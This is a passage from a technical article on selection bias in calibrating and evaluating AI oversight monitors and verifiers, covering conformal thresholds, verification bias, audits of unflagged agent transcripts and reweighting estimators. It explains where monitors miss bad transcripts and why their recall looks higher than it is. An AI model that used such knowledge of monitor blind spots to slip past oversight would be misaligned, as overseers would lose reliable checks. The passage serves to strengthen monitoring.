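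The paper warns about selection bias in "confirmed-legitimate" cases, which can push the false-positive rate well above its target when an existing system did the clearing. Suppose an earlier monitor removed the 10% of legitimate cases it scored as most suspicious, and a new monitor ranks cases the same way. The developer calibrates the new monitor on the remaining 90%, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. Its threshold then flags the top 5% of those remaining cases, which is 4.5% of all legitimate cases. If the new monitor replaces the old one, it will also flag the 10% that were missing from the calibration set. The false-positive rate is then 14.5%, or 1,450 false alarms per 10,000 legitimate cases instead of 500.

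The 72% and the 14.5% come from the same formula. If a filter removes a share r of the cases, and all of them would have been errors at the new threshold, the true error rate is

r + α(1 − r)

which is 28% in the first example and 14.5% in the second. *ConformalGuard* gives a general upper limit of α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event). In these examples ε equals r, so the limits are 30% and 15%, and both filters come close to the worst possible. If the two monitors' rankings were unrelated, the earlier monitor would remove good cases at random as far as the new one is concerned, and the rate would stay at 5%.

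To reduce the bias, *ConformalGuard* matches the calibration set to the test set on recorded features, such as whether an email has full headers. This helps with differences in the mix of emails, but it can't bring back suspicious-looking good cases if the earlier monitor removed them all. Even an ordinary difference in sources can raise the false alarm rate. A BERT classifier calibrated on legitimate emails from the Enron collection flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. For GPT-4o calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, the rate rose from 0.1% to 1.7%.

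Developers may also delete the highest-scoring calibration cases on purpose, because a set of supposedly good cases often contains some bad ones, particularly if an AI judge labelled them. In Mouzouni's experiments, a judge that read each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect ones. Bad cases with high scores push the threshold up, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms than permitted and misses more bad cases. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) calls deleting the top scores "Naive-Trim" and finds that it can push false alarms well past the target, because some of the deleted cases are good. The paper proposes using a limited labelling budget to identify the bad cases before removing them.

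### Filters that leave the guarantee intact

A filter is harmless if the developer fixes it in advance, it uses only information available in deployment, and it treats deployment cases exactly as it treated calibration cases. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) states this formally for a system that classifies medical images and refers some of them to a doctor. The filter is a fixed function of the image and the outputs of a frozen model. If the original calibration and test cases are exchangeable, then the accepted calibration cases are exchangeable with an accepted test case, and the ranking argument still works.

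Each condition rules out a common mistake. A correctness filter needs the true label, so nobody can apply it to a new case. A monitor that filtered the calibration cases but has since been retired won't filter the new ones. If a developer looks at the calibration results before choosing the gate, the calibration cases influence the gate but the new case doesn't. Akhtar and Tanveer avoid this by choosing and adjusting the gate on separate data before they open the final calibration set.

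The guarantee then covers only accepted cases. Suppose the old monitor in the earlier example stays in place and the new one receives only the cases the old one lets through. The new monitor's false-positive rate on those cases is 5%, but the combined false-positive rate is 14.5%, because the old monitor stops 10% of all good cases and the new one stops 5% of the remaining 90%.

A strict gate can leave few cases for the guarantee to cover. When Akhtar and Tanveer moved one model from dermoscopy images to ordinary clinical photographs, the gate referred 83% of the cases to a doctor. For the rest, the returned set included the true diagnosis 99.7% of the time, but it contained an average of 4.98 of the five possible diagnoses. They note that this coverage was measured, not guaranteed, because images from a new source may not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

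### Selecting cases after calibration

Sometimes the calibration data is sound and the selection comes later. A company may calibrate an overseer on a random sample, then act only on the outputs that the overseer rates highest. If 10% of all outputs have errors and those errors all fall in the selected fifth, the error rate there is 50%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a case from drug discovery in which prediction sets had a nominal error rate of 1%. Among compounds whose sets contained only the label "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

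The remedy is to calibrate only on cases that would have been selected in the same circumstances. The method swaps each calibration case with the selected new case and runs the selection rule again. If the rule selects the calibration case in its new position, the method adds that case to a reference set. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile, computed from the reference set alone. If the rule also uses labels, the method repeats this for each label the new case might have.

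For example, if a rule selects the ten highest-scoring outputs in a batch, the reference set is all calibration cases that score above the highest-scoring output that wasn't selected. Jin and Ren prove that the threshold has the promised coverage for selected cases, as long as the order of the calibration cases doesn't affect the selection and the calibration and new cases were exchangeable before selection. The developer also has to be able to rerun the rule, which is difficult if a person made the selection by judgment.

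This method shrinks the calibration set. If 2% of 1,000 calibration cases are in the reference set, the developer has 20 cases and can't guarantee an error rate below 1/21, or about 5%. The method also can't fix a calibration set that contains only correct cases, because those cases were never exchangeable with new ones.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If a filter has already run and its keep probabilities are known, weights can sometimes undo it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version of the method in which each calibration score counts in proportion to

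w(x) = (frequency of x in the target population) / (frequency of x in the calibration data)

This weight is proportional to 1/P(R = 1 | x), where P(R = 1 | x) is the probability that the filter keeps a case with features x. The new case also gets a weight, which the method places at an infinitely high score because the case's true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight, adding from the lowest score up, reaches 1 − α of the total.

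According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this requires that the developer know the ratio w(x) and that the filter leave the distribution of the label given x unchanged. In missing-data terms, the labels must be missing at random. The filter must also have some chance of keeping every kind of case (overlap), because a kind it never keeps would need an infinite weight. The book gives a similar method for label shift, with weights that depend on the label. Neither method helps with a calibration set that contains only correct cases, because the filter had no chance of keeping an incorrect one.

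Correct weights can't make up for having too few labels. Take again the company that labels half of its high-scoring transcripts and 1% of its low-scoring ones. It has labels for 50 bad transcripts from the high group, each with a weight of 2, and one from the low group, with a weight of 100. It wants to set a new monitor's threshold so that the monitor misses at most 10% of bad transcripts. For a new transcript from the low group, the weight at infinity is 100 out of a total of 300, or 33%. That exceeds the permitted 10%, so the method flags every transcript in the low group. The guarantee holds, but the threshold is useless, because one labelled example isn't enough to show how the new monitor scores bad transcripts in that group.

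*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for estimating this loss, the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 200² / (50 × 2² + 100²), or 3.9, so the company's 51 labelled bad transcripts are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

The weighted guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. A developer who wants a guarantee for nearly every calibration set may need many more labels. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller, although most cases need almost no correction.

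### Certificates that rarely appear

The coverage guarantee limits how often an answer excludes the true label. A developer who lets a verifier accept answers without further checks cares more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how well a developer can limit that share with few labels. The study used seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, about 37,000 graded reasoning traces and five verifier signals. One signal was the model's confidence in its own words, and another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each model had 67 to 158 calibration problems from GSM8K.

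The standard procedure ranks the calibration traces by verifier score and looks for the largest top group whose error rate is, with high confidence, below a target α. It sets the threshold at the bottom of that group, and the verifier accepts new traces that score above it. If no group passes, the procedure sets no threshold and the verifier accepts nothing. The probability that the procedure sets a threshold that misses the target is at most δ, which Balaji set to 10%.

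Small calibration sets often can't pass this test. Suppose α is also 10%. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, a group of m accepted traces would contain no errors with probability 0.9^m. The procedure divides δ among up to 20 group sizes, so this probability has to be 0.5% or less, which takes 51 accepted traces with no errors. If 5% of the accepted traces are wrong, the group has to contain about 195, more than any calibration set in the study.

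The 10% limit on failures also means less than it seems to. A procedure that issues nothing can't fail, so all the failures happen when it issues a threshold. If P(fire) is the probability that it issues one, then

P(threshold misses the target | threshold issued) ≤ δ / P(fire)

With δ at 10% and P(fire) at 5%, the limit is above 1, so every threshold the developer sees could be wrong. In a simulation with known error rates, the procedure failed in at most 0.3% of calibration draws. But in one setting it issued a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. Most failures were small, with a median error rate 4% to 12% above the target in nearly all settings.

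On the real data, too, the procedure usually had a low chance of issuing a threshold. With a target of three quarters of the model's own error rate, it issued one in at most 10% of draws for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and signal. Balaji improved on this by fixing the candidate thresholds on training data and testing them in a set order until one fails, which avoids dividing δ among them. This raised the average probability of issuing a threshold from 10% to 28% and the average share of traces accepted from 5% to 16%.

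In another experiment, Balaji calibrated thresholds on ordinary traces, then used the verifier to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 traces for each new problem. This method, called best-of-n selection, is a common way to use a verifier. The table shows the error rate among accepted traces, divided by the target, for the four combinations that produced thresholds often enough to measure.

| Model and signal | Calibration draws with a threshold | Error relative to target, one trace | Error relative to target, best of 32 |
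|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The target for Qwen3-4B was about 10%, so with the probe the error rate rose from roughly 9% to 15%. That estimate comes from about 50 of 1,000 random splits of the same problems, so it is uncertain. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all splits, because most splits accepted nothing. A developer who looked only at that percentage would think the guarantee still held.

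Best-of-n selection can change how often traces with a given verifier score are wrong. Whether a trace is selected depends on the other traces for the same problem as well as its own score, and so on how hard the problem is. Suppose that on an easy problem every trace is right and has a 60% chance of passing the threshold, while on a hard one every trace is wrong and has a 3% chance. With one trace per problem and equal numbers of easy and hard problems, about 5% of accepted traces are wrong. With 32 independent traces per problem, the best one passes on nearly every easy problem and on 62% of the hard ones, so 38% of accepted traces are wrong.

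The valid correction, following Jin and Ren's recommendation, is to choose the calibration traces by the same best-of-32 rule. When Balaji did this, the verifier accepted at most 0.5% of traces on average in three of the four combinations. Acceptance rose only for the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, from 9% to 22%, because the probe's choices had lowered the model's error rate to 12%, already below the 16% target.

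The thresholds also often failed on harder tasks. When Balaji applied the GSM8K thresholds to other benchmarks, the error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The accepted traces were barely better than the model's traces overall, with a median error rate of 94% of the model's overall rate on the new task.

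### Calibrated scores in a chain of filters

Many developers rely on a calibrated score instead of a conformal method. If 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are correct, they can set the threshold at 0.9 and expect at most 10% errors at that score. That expectation also depends on which cases reach the threshold. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model scores how relevant an advertisement is to a search and several filters then remove candidates before an auction. The study had relevance labels for samples from every stage, including advertisements that no user saw.

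Before filtering, the model's calibration error was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in the other. After filtering, it was 7.84 and 8.09 points, although the model had not changed. The real increase may be more than four- to fivefold, because chance may account for much of the error measured before filtering. The researchers sorted 25,000 candidates per region and stage into 50 bins of 500, and with bins that small, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an apparent error of between one and two points.

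To find the cause, Somani and colleagues used an identity for the residual, which is the outcome Y minus the score S. With A = 1 for candidates that survive the filter,

E[Y − S | A = 1, S] = E[Y − S | S] + Cov(Y − S, A | S) / P(A = 1 | S)

A calibrated score stays calibrated if the covariance is zero at every score. This holds for filters that use only the score, and for filters that use only the information the score is based on, provided that the model has used that information perfectly. It fails when the filter responds to something else that predicts the outcome. In the advertising system, the survivors were on average less relevant than their scores indicated, by 7.3 points in one region and 7.8 in the other. Nearly all of this gap came from differences between survivors and other candidates with similar scores. Errors already in the model contributed less than a point.

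Improving the original model's calibration therefore couldn't have solved the problem. The researchers instead fitted a correction to about 500,000 labelled candidates that had survived the filters, and tested it on live traffic for 20 days. Calibration error before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system also showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer advertisements, respectively, mainly because poor ones had passed a fixed quality threshold under the old scores.

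Somani and colleagues' simulations on public data support the explanation. When the filter used the same features as the score, the average gap between outcomes and scores shifted by less than one percentage point. When the filter had information that the score lacked, the gap on one dataset shifted by 6.8 points in one direction or 7.7 in the other, depending on whether the filter kept the top or the bottom of its ranking. On a second dataset, both filters shifted the gap in the same direction, by less than a point. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict the size or direction of the error without labels from the survivors. Their correction also changes which advertisements survive later stages, so they advise refitting it periodically.

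## Measure what the overseer misses

When a company monitors its own AI agents, human reviewers usually read and label only the transcripts that the monitor flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this practice at leading AI companies, where monitors check transcripts after the work is finished. From these labels, a company can estimate the monitor's precision but not its recall, because reviewers never see the bad transcripts that the monitor passed.

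Checking only the cases an overseer flags can make it look more reliable than it is. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI model labelled job postings as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found nearly all the labels correct. But in the groups of postings most likely to be remote, up to 26% of those without the label were remote too.

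Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes one form, partial verification, in which doctors give the definitive test mainly to people whose first test was positive. This makes the first test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. The same bias makes a monitor's recall and false-positive rate both look too high, as they did under the score-based filter described earlier.

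In differential verification, every case is checked, but cases that test negative get a less reliable check. This happens if a company has experts read the flagged transcripts but counts an unflagged transcript as good whenever no user complained. Bad transcripts that were neither flagged nor complained about then count as correct passes, which makes recall look too high and the false-positive rate too low.

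Developers also test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions, so the true label is known in advance. GovAI points out that the results are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. It adds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer, although later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

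OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this means little if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose 20 of 100 bad transcripts are obvious, and the monitor catches those 20 and 10 of the other 80. If employees report only obvious cases, the monitor flags every transcript they report, but its recall is 30%.

### Correcting for cases nobody reviewed

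Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction for cases where people review some of the unflagged pile. Let n₁ be the number of flagged cases, m₁ the number of those that people reviewed, and b₁ the number of reviewed cases that were bad. Let n₀, m₀ and b₀ be the same counts for unflagged cases. Then

estimated bad cases caught = n₁ × b₁ / m₁

estimated bad cases missed = n₀ × b₀ / m₀

corrected recall = caught / (caught + missed)

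*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the method with a cancer-screening example that works equally well for transcripts. In the transcript version, a monitor reads 500 transcripts and flags 100. People review 75 of the flagged transcripts and find 50 bad, and they review 40 of the 400 unflagged ones and find 5 bad.

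Among the reviewed transcripts, the monitor caught 50 of 55 bad ones, a recall of 91%. After correction, it is estimated to have caught 67 bad transcripts (100 × 50/75) and missed 50 (400 × 5/40). This lowers recall to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%. The uncorrected figures therefore overstate both the share of bad transcripts the monitor catches and the share of good ones it flags.

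The correction assumes that labels are missing at random, which here means that the decision to review a transcript depended only on whether the monitor flagged it. Suppose instead that reviewers picked the 40 unflagged transcripts because something about them looked wrong, and that only 2% of the other 360 are bad. The monitor then missed about 12 bad transcripts instead of 50. Its recall is about 85%, and the "corrected" figure of 57% is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. If reviewers had chosen transcripts that looked especially harmless, the correction would overestimate recall instead. When the reason for choosing a case was recorded, analysts can include it in the correction, and Cronin and Vickers cite a method for this by Hunink and colleagues.

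Even when the assumption holds, the answer depends heavily on a few cases. The next table varies only the number of misses reviewers find among the 40 unflagged transcripts.

| Misses found | Estimated misses among all 400 | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

One transcript can move the result by 13 points. If 5 of 40 transcripts are misses, the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 27%, which puts recall between about 38% and 80%, even if the estimate for flagged transcripts is exactly right.

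Cronin and Vickers also tested the correction in a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75. About 10% of people got the definitive test, and the probability of getting it rose with the screening score, from 0.6% in the lowest tenth to 34% in the highest. Because that probability depended only on the score, the labels were missing at random.

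Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so it had little bias. But the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, a spread about as wide as the uncertainty in a fully checked study of 100 people. The 95% confidence intervals for the AUC contained the true value only 77% of the time.

Checking more people didn't help when almost nobody with a low score was checked. Coverage fell to 67% in a version where 60% of people got the definitive test but low scorers were mostly left out. It was 93% when only 10% got the test but the checks were spread more evenly across the scores. The number of misses that reviewers find matters more than the total number of cases they review.

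Published medical studies show the same contrast. One study of a cervical cancer test had 435 participants, 122 of whom got the definitive examination. It found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have cut that figure to 70%. A heart-disease study with 14,273 patients found 32 misses and reported 65%. Finding 25 misses would have raised its result only to 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it only to 62%.

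### Auditing the unflagged cases

Labeling flagged cases, however thoroughly, cannot replace labeling unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. If people label every flagged case and nothing else, they get the same labels whether the unflagged cases are all good or all bad. Any method that calculates an upper limit on misses from those labels therefore gives the same limit either way. To be reliable, that limit has to allow for every unflagged case being bad.

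A sound audit takes four steps:

1. Fix the monitor, its threshold and the audit plan before anyone sees the audit labels.
2. List all the unflagged cases and draw some by lot, either from the whole list or separately from groups such as score bands or task types. Record each case's probability of selection, and give every group some chance.
3. Mix the drawn cases with flagged ones and hide the monitor's verdicts from the reviewers.
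4. Estimate the total number of misses by counting each one found as 1 divided by its probability of selection, then calculate an upper limit.

If the developer lowers the threshold after reading the misses, they need fresh labels to certify the new threshold. Hiding the monitor's verdicts from reviewers prevents what Pavlou and colleagues call diagnostic review bias. In medicine, this means that people look harder for evidence of disease when they know the first test was positive. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the monitor passed a transcript may read it less carefully.

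For a simple random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is the highest rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. If n draws contain no misses, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. It takes 59 draws with no misses to show that at most 5% of unflagged cases are bad, 299 to show at most 1%, and 598 to show at most 0.5%.

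These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad case. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) allows for missed violations in planning an audit of this kind. Ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an AI scanner catches half of them.

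### When bad outputs are rare

A monitor's recall can be very low even if only 1% of the transcripts it leaves unflagged are bad. Suppose a monitor reads slightly more than 100,000 transcripts and leaves 100,000 unflagged. People review all the flagged ones and find 50 bad. They also review 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find none bad. The Begg and Greenes formula gives a recall of 100%. But finding none bad in 300 is also consistent with a miss rate of about 1%, which is nearly 1,000 misses, so recall could be as low as 5%.

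The next table shows how many clean draws the company would need to do better. It uses the exact calculation for sampling without replacement, at 95% confidence.

| Clean draws from 100,000 | Most misses that could remain | Lowest possible recall with 50 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 992 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 98 | 34% |
| 6,000 | 48 | 51% |
| 21,000 | 12 | 81% |

A better sampling plan can reduce the number of labels needed, but only to a minimum. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit, even one that uses earlier labels to choose each case, needs on the order of N₀/m labels, where N₀ is the number of unflagged cases and m is the number of misses it has to rule out. To rule out 13 or more misses here, an audit that passes a pile with no misses at least 90% of the time has to label about 6,500 cases on average. An audit that labels too few cases will probably overlook all 13 misses,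 because they could be anywhere among the 100,000. The simple random audit in the last row needs about three times the 6,500-label minimum.

Sampling by score band can still be worthwhile if most misses score just below the threshold, because extra draws there will find more of them and give a steadier estimate of the total. But it may weaken the guarantee. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged transcripts are in the band just below the threshold, and the company splits 3,000 draws equally between that band and the other 95,000. If all the draws are clean, the larger group alone could still contain almost 190 misses, compared with 98 in total if the company had drawn all 3,000 from the whole pile without regard to score.

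The estimate for the flagged pile adds uncertainty too if people review only part of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle this by combining a lower limit on the bad cases caught with an upper limit on those missed:

recall ≥ lowest plausible caught / (lowest plausible caught + highest plausible missed)

For the 500 transcripts, the overseer caught at least 55 and missed at most 107, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. The lower limit on recall is therefore 34% with 95% confidence overall, far below the estimate of 57%.

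### Recent audits of excluded cases

Mohl and colleagues used AI scanners to look for flaws in benchmarks for AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. They aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, so flagged transcripts were heavily overrepresented in the graded sample. For one flaw, unclear instructions about answer format, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught 14 of the 20 violations in the sample, a recall of 70%. When the researchers weighted each transcript by the inverse of its probability of selection, estimated recall fell to 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

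The weighted figure was lower for all four flaws and for both scanner models, though often by much less. The GPT-5.4 scanner's recall for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing fell only from 95% to 93%. Even the weighted figures may be too high, because the graders could see the scanners' output and may have overlooked violations that the scanners also missed. The four test sets also had only 10 to 62 confirmed violations each, and Mohl and colleagues estimate that a usable measure of recall takes about 100. If 10% of transcripts contain a violation, finding 100 in a random sample means reading about 1,000 transcripts.

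*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026), a study of software bugs, used AI models to screen 7,509 public reports for a particular kind of failure. The models excluded 6,729. Two people then reviewed a random sample of 600 excluded reports without seeing the models' decisions. They found four that should have been kept, so 99.3% of the sampled exclusions were right. At that rate, the models wrongly excluded about 45 reports in total (95% interval 14 to 111). People had confirmed 264 of the reports that passed, so the filter's recall was about 85% (range 70% to 95%).

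The reviewers drew the 600 reports in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one of the missed reports. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have estimated a recall of 100%. The second batch alone would have given 72%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) audits a verifier that checks claims in AI-written medical answers against published guidelines. The audit covered all 606 claims that the verifier rejected on its first pass and found 284 real errors. These labels can't measure recall, because people could confirm an error only if at least one of the system's four versions had flagged that claim or another in the same answer. Together, the four versions caught every confirmed error, but any errors in answers that none of them flagged went uncounted.

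The researchers sampled 300 of the accepted claims and had a stronger AI model judge them again, and it disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289 without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims and two of the others were wrong. Pooling the 100 reviewed claims gives an error rate of 5%, but each undisputed claim in the review represents more than three in the sample. Weighting for this gives a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

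This figure, which Masimov and colleagues call the miss rate, is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of wrong claims that the verifier accepts. If that share holds across all 14,274 accepted claims, about 452 of them are wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. The verifier caught 284 errors, so its recall would be about 39%, and possibly anywhere from 23% to 75%.

### Using another model instead of labels

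The second model in that audit was good at finding suspicious claims. Of the accepted claims it disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. However, Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that using the model's verdicts as labels instead of the doctor's can't provide a guarantee. The paper is about calibration error rather than recall, but its proof uses the same kind of argument as the one about flagged cases.

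Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. In one case, 900 answers are right and the calibration error is zero. In another, every answer is wrong and the error is 90 percentage points. The prompts, answers, stated confidence and any opinion another model forms from them are the same in both cases. An estimate based only on these signals is therefore also the same, so it is off by at least 45 points in one of the cases. More questions or a more capable judge won't change this.

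Wang says the worst-case error is at least 50 points. The printed proof uses a gap of 100 points between confidence and accuracy, which is possible only if the model's stated confidence is 0% or 100%. For other models the limit is lower, as in the example, but the argument still works.

The theorem leaves more room for AI judges than Wang's summary of it, that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information". It covers the worst case, in which any pattern of right and wrong answers is possible, but often some patterns can be ruled out. For example, 17 × 24 can't be 400, so a judge that can multiply will detect that error. A judge can also be informative on harder questions if developers have measured its accuracy on labelled cases and have good reason to think its accuracy will be similar on new ones. But they need labels for some of the new cases to check this.

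Access to a model's internal workings doesn't remove the need for labels either. According to Wang, such access helps only if it narrows the possible relationships between confidence and accuracy to a family with a few unknown numbers, which people can estimate from a labelled sample.

Wang's experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. They compare models' stated confidence with the size of the calibration gap and usually find no significant correlation. But some of these tests had very little data. In several, the correlation is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, the value a standard test gives for that correlation with only three data points.

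How precisely an auditor can measure calibration error depends on which answers are labeled. Let ε be the model's error rate, m the number of labels, and L a limit on how quickly the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. Wang shows that with randomly drawn answers, the smallest achievable uncertainty about calibration error is roughly (Lε/m)^(1/3). If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, it is roughly (ε/m)^(1/2). With L = 1, an error rate of 1% and 10,000 labels, and ignoring constant factors, the uncertainty is 1 percentage point for random answers, which is as large as the error rate itself, and 0.1 points when the auditor chooses the confidence levels.

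### Comparing a monitor with its replacement

A company replacing its monitor will probably test the new one on transcripts people have already labelled, most of which the old monitor flagged. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated this kind of comparison. Each case had an underlying tendency to be positive (for a monitor, bad), and half were positive. A classifier scored 1,000 cases, and the 500 highest-scoring became the test data.

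In one set of simulations, the classifiers had a true AUC of 0.830. Their measured AUC averaged 0.719 on data they had selected themselves and 0.936 on data selected by an equally accurate classifier with uncorrelated scores. So if a company tested its old monitor and an equally accurate replacement with uncorrelated scores on the cases the old monitor had flagged, the replacement would appear far better.

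The old monitor does badly because it gave every case in the test a high score, which leaves less variation in its scores to separate good transcripts from bad ones. The replacement does well because the only good transcripts in the test are those the old monitor flagged by mistake. These look bad by the old monitor's criteria, so they can be good only if they look very good in other respects, which the replacement responds to.

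This example is extreme, because the two scores together explain 98% of the variation in the underlying tendency. Real monitors tend to respond to many of the same cues. Cook found that a weak positive correlation between the tested classifier's scores and those of the classifier that chose the data still raised the measured AUC, but a stronger one lowered it. In one case, the classifier that chose the data was highly accurate and combined the tested classifier's score with an independent signal, and the measured AUC was 0.683. Cook gives the correlation between the two classifiers' scores as 0.5, although the set-up implies about 0.71. A company that doesn't know how closely its monitors' scores are correlated can't tell which way the comparison is biased.

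Cook also offers a correction, which estimates the classifier's accuracy from the selected data and draws the ROC curve that this accuracy implies. When a classifier had chosen its own test data, the corrected AUC averaged 0.830, the true value. It averaged 0.854 with the uncorrelated classifier and 0.779 in the strongly correlated case, where individual results varied widely. The method assumes that the scores and the underlying tendency follow a joint normal distribution, which the simulations satisfied by design.

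A better comparison runs both monitors on all the transcripts and has people label random samples of the ones on which they disagree. Suppose both monitors flag the same 60 bad transcripts. The new one also flags 1,000 transcripts that the old one passes, and 10 in a random sample of 200 are bad, which suggests 50 in total. The old one flags 800 that the new one passes, and 4 in a random sample of 200 are bad, which suggests 16. The new monitor therefore catches about 110 bad transcripts and the old one about 76, so the new one's recall is about 1.45 times the old one's. The company also has to sample the transcripts that neither monitor flagged to find out whether the two recalls are, for example, 90% and 62% or only 9% and 6%.

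## Correct estimates after the filter has run

A developer who plans an audit can choose the cases at random. Often, though, a filter has already determined which cases were labeled, and the developer has to use those labels to draw conclusions about all outputs. The right method depends on how much the developer knows about the filter.

As before, X is the record of a case, Y is its true label (1 for good, 0 for bad), and R indicates whether the filter kept the case. The examples estimate the average of Y, which is the share of good outputs. The same methods can estimate recall, which is the share of outputs that are both bad and flagged divided by the share that are bad.

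### Known keep probabilities

Let π(X) be the probability that the filter keeps the label of a case with features X. Inverse-probability weighting counts each kept label 1/π(X) times:

estimate = mean of R × Y / π(X) over all cases

Suppose an AI judge approves 8,000 of 10,000 answers and rejects 2,000. People label a random 1% of the approved answers and a random 20% of the rejected ones. Of the labelled answers, 68 of the 80 approved ones are right, and 100 of the 400 rejected ones. Only 35% of the labelled answers are right, because most of them were rejected ones. To correct for this, each labelled approved answer is weighted by 100 and each labelled rejected answer by 5, since they represent that many answers in the full set. The estimate is then 68 × 100 + 100 × 5 = 7,300 right answers, or 73%, so the judge's 80% approval rate is too high an estimate.

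Begg and Greenes' correction is the special case of this weighting in which the monitor's flag is the only recorded feature. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same kind of weights. All of these methods require overlap and labels that are missing at random. Weighting would have failed here if people had labelled only approved answers, because rejected answers would have had no chance of being labelled.

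Small keep probabilities also make an estimate unstable. In the example, one more wrong answer among the 80 approved ones would lower the estimate by one percentage point, while one more among the 400 rejected ones would lower it by 0.05 points.

The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by adding a prediction m(X), the estimated probability that an answer is good. It needs a prediction for every case, labelled or not:

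estimate = mean of m(X) + (R / π(X)) × (Y − m(X))

The first term averages the predictions, and the second corrects them with the errors that people found. If m is the judge's verdict, the first term comes to 8,000 good answers. People found 12 wrong answers among the approved ones, representing 1,200, and 100 right answers among the rejected ones, representing 500. The estimate is therefore 8,000 − 1,200 + 500 = 7,300, which matches the weighted figure because the labelled shares are exactly 1% and 20%. With more detailed predictions, the doubly robust estimate usually varies less than the weighted one, because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors.

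The estimate is correct on average if either π or m is right. To see why, let π* be the true keep probability and μ the true probability that an answer is good. Among cases with the same X, the formula averages m + (π*/π)(μ − m), so its error is

(π*/π − 1) × (μ − m)

The first factor is zero if π is right, and the second is zero if m is right. If both are slightly wrong, the error is small. For example, a keep probability off by a tenth and a prediction off by 10 points produce an error of about 1 point.

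Suppose people labelled 20% of the rejected answers, but the developer believes they labelled 10%. Weighting then gives 78%. The doubly robust estimate with the judge's verdict as m is also 78%, because both the assumed labelling rate and m are wrong. If m is instead 85% for approved answers and 25% for rejected ones, the prediction errors cancel within each group and the estimate returns to 73%.

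This protection requires the labels to be missing at random. If the filter used unrecorded information related to the true label, fitting a better m to the kept labels or a better π to X will not fix the estimate.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

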